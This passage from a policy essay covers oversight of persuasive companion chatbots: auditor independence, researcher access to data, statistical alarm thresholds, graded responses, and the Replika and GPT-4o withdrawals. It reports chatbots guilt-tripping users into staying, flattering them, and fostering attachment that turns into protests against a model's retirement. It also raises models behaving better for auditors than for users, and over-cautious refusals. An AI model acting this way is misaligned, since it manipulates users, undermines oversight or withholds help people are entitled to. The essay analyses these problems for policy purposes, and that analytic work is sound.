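OpenAI will select and pay its own auditor, as every company with a designated service does. The DSA rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

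An auditor that wants its contract renewed next year still has a reason to be lenient. Regulators could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors from an approved list, or by fixing appointments for several years so that a company can't drop its auditor after a bad report. Either change would also make it harder to replace an incompetent auditor, which is a real drawback while few firms know how to test a chatbot for manipulation.

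An independent auditor may also check too little. If a company's risk assessment covers false election information but not guilt trips, a timid auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedure without ever testing for guilt trips. Auditors should be free to add their own tests and to run them from accounts the company can't recognise, because otherwise the company, or the model, could treat the auditor better than its users.

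Academic work raises similar questions. The best-known trial of chatbot companionship was a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Working with a company can give researchers data they couldn't get elsewhere, and the company's involvement doesn't make a study wrong, but readers should know whether the company could have blocked publication. Metaxa and Engler have a different interest, since they run a monitoring project and argue for more spending on monitoring.

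### Why access shouldn't depend on goodwill

Social media companies once voluntarily gave researchers access to a good deal of data, then withdrew much of it. Twitter ended free access to its programming interface in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. Metaxa and Engler describe the companies' commitment to outside research as "intermittent and half-hearted", and argue that AI companies face many of the same incentives, because data can lead to public criticism.

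Companies can obstruct data donation too. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose volunteers had installed a browser extension to share the political ads they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. Metaxa and Engler therefore want legislators to protect public-interest research on chatbots from lawsuits. Such a law should also stop companies from closing the accounts of researchers who follow agreed rules.

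A legal right to data is more durable than an invitation from the company, but companies may still resist it. The European Commission fined X partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

#### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Companies have good reason to be careful about sharing user data with outside researchers. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy. Chat histories are more intimate than that data, which is a strong argument for having researchers study them on a secure system instead of sending copies to universities. But counts, trial results and the minutes of a launch meeting needn't identify any user, so privacy is a weak reason to withhold them.

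Trade secrets deserve some protection too, since a rival could learn a lot from a reward model or the details of its training. Under the DSA, a company can ask the regulator to amend a researcher's request if the disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information, but it must propose another way to provide the data. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold data from regulators and auditors, who must keep what they see confidential.

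Security is a legitimate reason to restrict access to data on persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly so that nobody could use them to train a more persuasive model. A company's trial data would be even more useful for such training because it would include far more conversations and a record of what users later bought. Auditors should be able to examine this data on the company's premises without taking a copy, and to publish the size of the effect without publishing the conversations.

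## Deciding when to act and what to do

Suppose an outside auditor confirms that the companion app still pleads with users to stay when they say goodnight. The safety team wants to remove the pleas by that evening, while the sales team wants another month of data. If the company hasn't already agreed what result is bad enough to act on, the people with the most to lose from acting will help make that decision.

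### Writing the rule before the result

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends that firms that depend on AI define in advance "how bad is too bad". For a persuasive chatbot, that means writing down the measure, the level, who decides, how fast, and whom the company will tell. The companion company might use these rules:

| Finding | Who decides, and how fast | First response | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
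| Guilt trips in more than 10% of sampled replies, confirmed by a second sample | Head of safety, one day | Restore the last approved version | Users |
| More severe declines in wellbeing than in the holdout group | Outside monitor of the trial, three days | Switch off the feature for everyone | Users and the regulator |
| One credible report that a child is in danger | Manager on call, one hour | Get help, preserve the logs, restrict the feature for minors | Guardian, and authorities where the law requires it |

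*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes pairing each trigger with an automatic action and a named reviewer. For example, if toxic replies exceed a limit, the system reverts to its last good version, and the safety lead must approve the fix. Nobody has tested this design, but one clear advantage is that the product team needs permission to resume, whereas in most companies the safety team would need permission to stop. The proposal also requires a written justification for changing a threshold after the results are in.

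How strong the evidence should be depends on the response. Suppose that, if the pleas are harmful, they would do 20 units of harm while the company gathers better data. Users would lose perhaps 1 unit of benefit if the company removed the pleas, so removing them is worthwhile if the chance that they are harmful is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Users might lose 12 units if the company closed the whole app, so the chance would have to be above 60%. Nobody can measure these units precisely, but colleagues who write down their estimates can see where they disagree.

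### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

Say the company checks a fresh sample of replies every week and raises an alarm if guilt trips have risen significantly at the 5% level. Even if the chatbot never changes, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

The company should expect two or three a year. Staff will then either withdraw harmless updates or learn to ignore the alarm.

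The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks, which allows each of 52 weekly checks about 0.1%. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) explains that this works even if the checks aren't independent, which is useful here because most of this week's users were also there last week. If the company tracks three measures, it has to divide by 156 instead of 52. Picking thresholds that would have raised no false alarms in the past is a poor substitute. In a simulation in the same paper, 12 measures with such thresholds raised at least one false alarm 98.5% of the time on new data.

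The correction makes real problems easier to miss. The table assumes that the approved version uses guilt trips in 8.8% of replies and that the company checks 1,500 independent replies a week.

| Rule | Alarm if the rate is above | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a rise to 11% in its first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level every week | 10.0% | 93% | 88% |
| 0.1% level every week | 11.1% | 5% | 45% |
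| 5% level, then a second sample at the 2% level | 10.0%, then 10.3% | 5% | 71% |

If the app sends 10 million replies a week, a rise from 8.8% to 11% means 220,000 more guilt trips a week. The strict rule would detect the rise about a week later on average than the uncorrected one. The company could avoid most of that delay by checking about 3,300 replies a week. Taking a second sample only after an alarm would take less checking, since a chatbot whose rate hasn't risen would need one only two or three times a year.

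Dividing by the number of checks doesn't help when a team watches a dashboard all day and nobody knows how many checks there will be. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes methods that remain valid however often someone looks. In a simple version, the company gives each new release a score of 1, then multiplies it by 1.25 for every guilt trip and by 0.976 for every other reply. Each factor is the probability of that kind of reply if the guilt-trip rate is 11%, divided by its probability if the rate is 8.8%. If the true rate is still 8.8%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the rate is 11% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 1,100 replies on average.

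The score shrinks while a chatbot behaves well, so it reacts slowly to a problem that begins months after release. The company also has to restart the score for every version because, as *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) warns, a threshold calibrated for one model carries no guarantee for the next. With 26 releases a year, the alarm level would have to rise from 20 to 520 to keep the year's risk of a false alarm at 5%.

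A company should also decide how many real problems it is willing to miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends setting tolerances for both missed problems and false alarms, and recalibrating thresholds on a schedule and after major changes. One false alarm a month may be acceptable when monitoring for danger to children, though even one a year may be too many for an annoying tone.

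### Six responses, from mildest to strongest

| Response | Speed | Can the company undo it? | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Hours | Yes | Leaves the problem in place; may hurt lonely people |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Yes | Can backfire without a retest |
| Limit a feature or a group | Hours, or weeks if it needs age checks | Mostly | Affects people who were not harmed; some move to less careful apps |
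| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Yes | Also removes the new version's improvements |
| Suspend the service | Hours | Yes, but some users won't return | Cuts off everyone, including people in distress |
| Withdraw it for good | Weeks, with notice | Rarely | Users lose a tool or a companion |

A company doesn't have to try these responses in order. It can use a quick, mild one while it prepares a stronger one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it changed GPT-4o's prompt the night before it began the rollback. If a child is in danger, it should skip the warning. According to Latham & Watkins, China's rules for companion services require a provider that discovers major safety risks to take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service.

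Warnings are the easiest response to overrate. They suit problems that users can avoid once they know about them, such as a loan chatbot favouring its sponsors. They help much less when someone knows that a companion chatbot is pleading with them to stay and still can't log off.

Rollbacks work only if the company has kept the old version and practised restoring it. *AI Application Operations* (2026) recommends preparing *runbooks* in advance, which are written guides that name the owner, the assessment steps and the fallback. A companion app's runbook should also cover memory, because the restored version may go on using notes that a clingy version stored, such as "user feels guilty about leaving".

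### The harm that action can do

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide, including for adults who had paid for it. Chatbots that had sent users flirtatious messages for months began replying "let's change the subject".

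*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Their share of all posts had not risen in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update, so the removal very probably caused the anger. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). That share is still small, and people in distress may have been more likely to post. In March, the company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

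There have been other cases like Replika. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 occasions on which a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of them. In 20 cases the company gave users no adequate information beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations.

For 19 of these events, the researchers tracked language in 44 Reddit communities. At the start of an average disruption, the odds that a post or comment expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%. The rise in suicidal expression was much larger when the change removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a character or a kind of conversation. Loneliness rose more when users got no practical help.

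These estimates are rough. The interval for the average rise in suicidal expression includes zero, the data cover only the first two weeks, and most events were included partly because users had complained about them. A classifier applied to Reddit posts also can't diagnose the people who wrote them. Still, the results suggest that a company should remove the harmful behaviour and leave as much of the rest as it can. In the companion app, the character could say a simple goodnight at the end of a conversation and keep its name, memories and sense of humour.

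### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. On 7 August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice, and it went ahead with the removal.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't present the retirement as a safety measure, though it had earlier said that one of GPT-5's improvements was less unhealthy emotional reliance than with GPT-4o. The retirement is therefore better evidence of how users react to a withdrawal than of how OpenAI responds to harm.

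Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that the 0.1% is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low for a service with 900 million weekly users, and according to The Decoder the number could be in the hundreds of thousands.

#### What users objected to

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many people were angry that they had no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most users thought.

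More than 20,000 people signed petitions before the second removal. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to keep the model available to paying adults. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused the company of breaking its promises and failing to give "plenty of notice". According to TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life*, it made things worse that the removal fell on the day before Valentine's Day and that a developer jokingly invited people to the model's funeral.

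#### What OpenAI offered

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it pointed users to new settings for warmth and enthusiasm and to ready-made styles such as "Friendly". Users could still open old conversations and continue them with newer models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until 3 April, but individual subscribers got no extension. In the notice, OpenAI acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some people but offered no help to anyone who was grieving.

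OpenAI also said that GPT-4o would remain available through its programming interface. However, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that chatgpt-4o-latest, the interface's continually updated ChatGPT version, disappeared on 17 February. The most recent fixed version left was from November 2024, so people who used it to recreate their companion would not get quite the same one.

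#### Whether attachment should delay a withdrawal

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional connection can lead people to oppose its retirement. On that view, the protests were a sign of a safety problem. If attachment gave users a veto, the products that created the most dependence would be the hardest to withdraw. But attachment alone doesn't prove manipulation, and some protesters had ordinary complaints about losing a tool they paid for.

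The better answer is to withdraw the model more carefully. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced people's sense of loss, especially among those most attached. If a model isn't causing urgent harm, its maker can give several months' notice. OpenAI has since given more notice than it gave for the model people loved most. In May 2026, it announced that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90.

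*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no major platform had deliberately designed an ending for users' relationships with its chatbots. It draws on research on grief to propose endings that direct users towards human contact. A simple version would let users save their conversations and say goodbye, then suggest people they could talk to. The chatbot should not urge users to petition against its removal.

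### Losing useful persuasion

Over-correction does less visible damage than a shutdown. Suppose a million smokers ask a chatbot about quitting, and it persuades 2% of them to try. If the company responds to a scandal by making the chatbot strictly neutral, and that halves its effect, 10,000 fewer people will try to quit, and this loss won't appear in incident reports.

Metaxa and Engler argue that whether persuasiveness is good or bad depends on how accurate the information is compared with other sources. They cite one study in which chatbots slightly reduced belief in false claims about elections by supplying specific facts, and another in which using a chatbot improved political knowledge as much as Google Search did. But there is some evidence that people learn less deeply from AI summaries than from searching the web.

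The benefits of personal advice are less certain. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, it left people no happier than the control group, so a company can't assume that advice helps just because people take it.

Over-caution is already a problem. In the notice that retired GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to fix "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Companies could catch this with a second set of test cases that call for a firm reply. For example, a user with crushing chest pain might say they'll wait until Monday to see a doctor. A chatbot that calmly lists the pros and cons should fail that test, even though it didn't manipulate the user. The set should also include users who are right, because contradicting them doesn't fix sycophancy.

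### The free-expression objection

If regulators can order a company to make its chatbot less influential, they can also decide which influence is excessive. A minister who loses a public debate about a tax may sincerely believe that chatbots manipulated the voters. China's rules on companion apps show that one law can combine protection from emotional dependence with a ban on unapproved accounts of history. Users also have an interest in hearing strong arguments, including ones that change their minds.

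Automatic filters for manipulation could also wrongly remove honest replies on the subjects where people most need them. Metaxa and Engler report a similar problem in moderation, where AI models were more likely to wrongly suppress speech about identity, for instance by flagging posts about disability as a self-harm risk.

There is a strong objection to thresholds based on changes in political opinion. If a chatbot moves people by 10 points with accurate arguments, a regulator shouldn't treat that shift as harm. The regulator has a better case for acting against methods such as invented facts, hidden sponsors and guilt trips. Officials can check that they are being fair by imagining the same method used to argue for the opposite conclusion. If an appeal to fear counts as manipulation when it supports a tax cut, it must also count when it supports a tax rise.

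Judging persuasion by its methods isn't perfectly neutral either, since a truthful warning about lung cancer also appeals to fear. Regulators should therefore publish their reasons, and companies should be able to challenge an order in court. The companion app is an easier case, because an order to stop it from pleading with users at bedtime wouldn't restrict the opinions available to them.

### What makes a company act

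A fine discourages a practice only if the chance of being fined, multiplied by the amount, exceeds what the practice earns. Suppose a start-up with €2 million in turnover increases its revenue by 10% through manipulative pleas to users. It gains €200,000 a year, while its maximum fine under the EU's ban on manipulation is €140,000, so the pleas would be profitable even if it were certain to be fined.

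For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €700 million. If pleading raised its revenue by 1%, it would gain €100 million a year, so the maximum fine would deter it if the chance of being fined that much were above one in seven. If regulators took two years to act, the gain would double and the chance would have to exceed two in seven. On paper, the maximum fines are high enough to deter large companies, but nobody has yet been fined under the ban, and a regulator may not impose the maximum.

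China's fines, at most about $30,000, are too small to matter to any successful app. New York's could be very large or modest, depending on how courts count violations. At $25,000 each, 10,000 flattering replies to teenagers would cost $250 million a day in theory, but a court might count them all as a single violation caused by one faulty design.

Lawsuits can compensate victims, but a company may run out of money before they end. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) links Character.AI's bankruptcy partly to its legal troubles. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs, so it isn't clear how much the lawsuits contributed. The company owed more than $50 million, and Disney's opening bid for its assets was $20 million. A family that won a large judgment against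 such a company might collect little of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a legal duty of care, expects the technology to remain in use under licence (*It's Time for Accountability*, 2026).

**Orders to stop** work faster and don't depend on how much money a company has. Italy gave Replika 20 days to comply, and the company changed its product worldwide. The order was written to protect Italian children, but the change distressed adults in other countries. Regulators should specify the behaviour that has to stop and ask how the company will treat people who depend on the rest of the product.

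App stores and model suppliers can be just as quick. Do and colleagues describe how the companion app SpicyChat lost its place on Apple's App Store, and how a model supplier's terms led to a cutoff at another service, Janitor AI. Either could hurt a start-up more than a fine. But these private companies can act without the public reasons or court review that a regulator's order should have.

**Publicity** is the fastest of all, but the least reliable guide to what is right. In April 2025, it helped expose a flattering version of GPT-4o within days. In August, it led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, although the company considered the replacement better at avoiding emotional reliance. The users most attached to a chatbot are likely to protest the loudest, and users it has harmed may say nothing.

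Larger fines would do little to fix this for small companies. If regulators caught only one offender in five, a fine would have to be five times the gain to deter the start-up. A fine that large, €1 million or half its annual turnover, would probably close the app and cut off everyone who relies on it. A quick order to remove the pleas, with daily penalties for ignoring it, would protect those users better.
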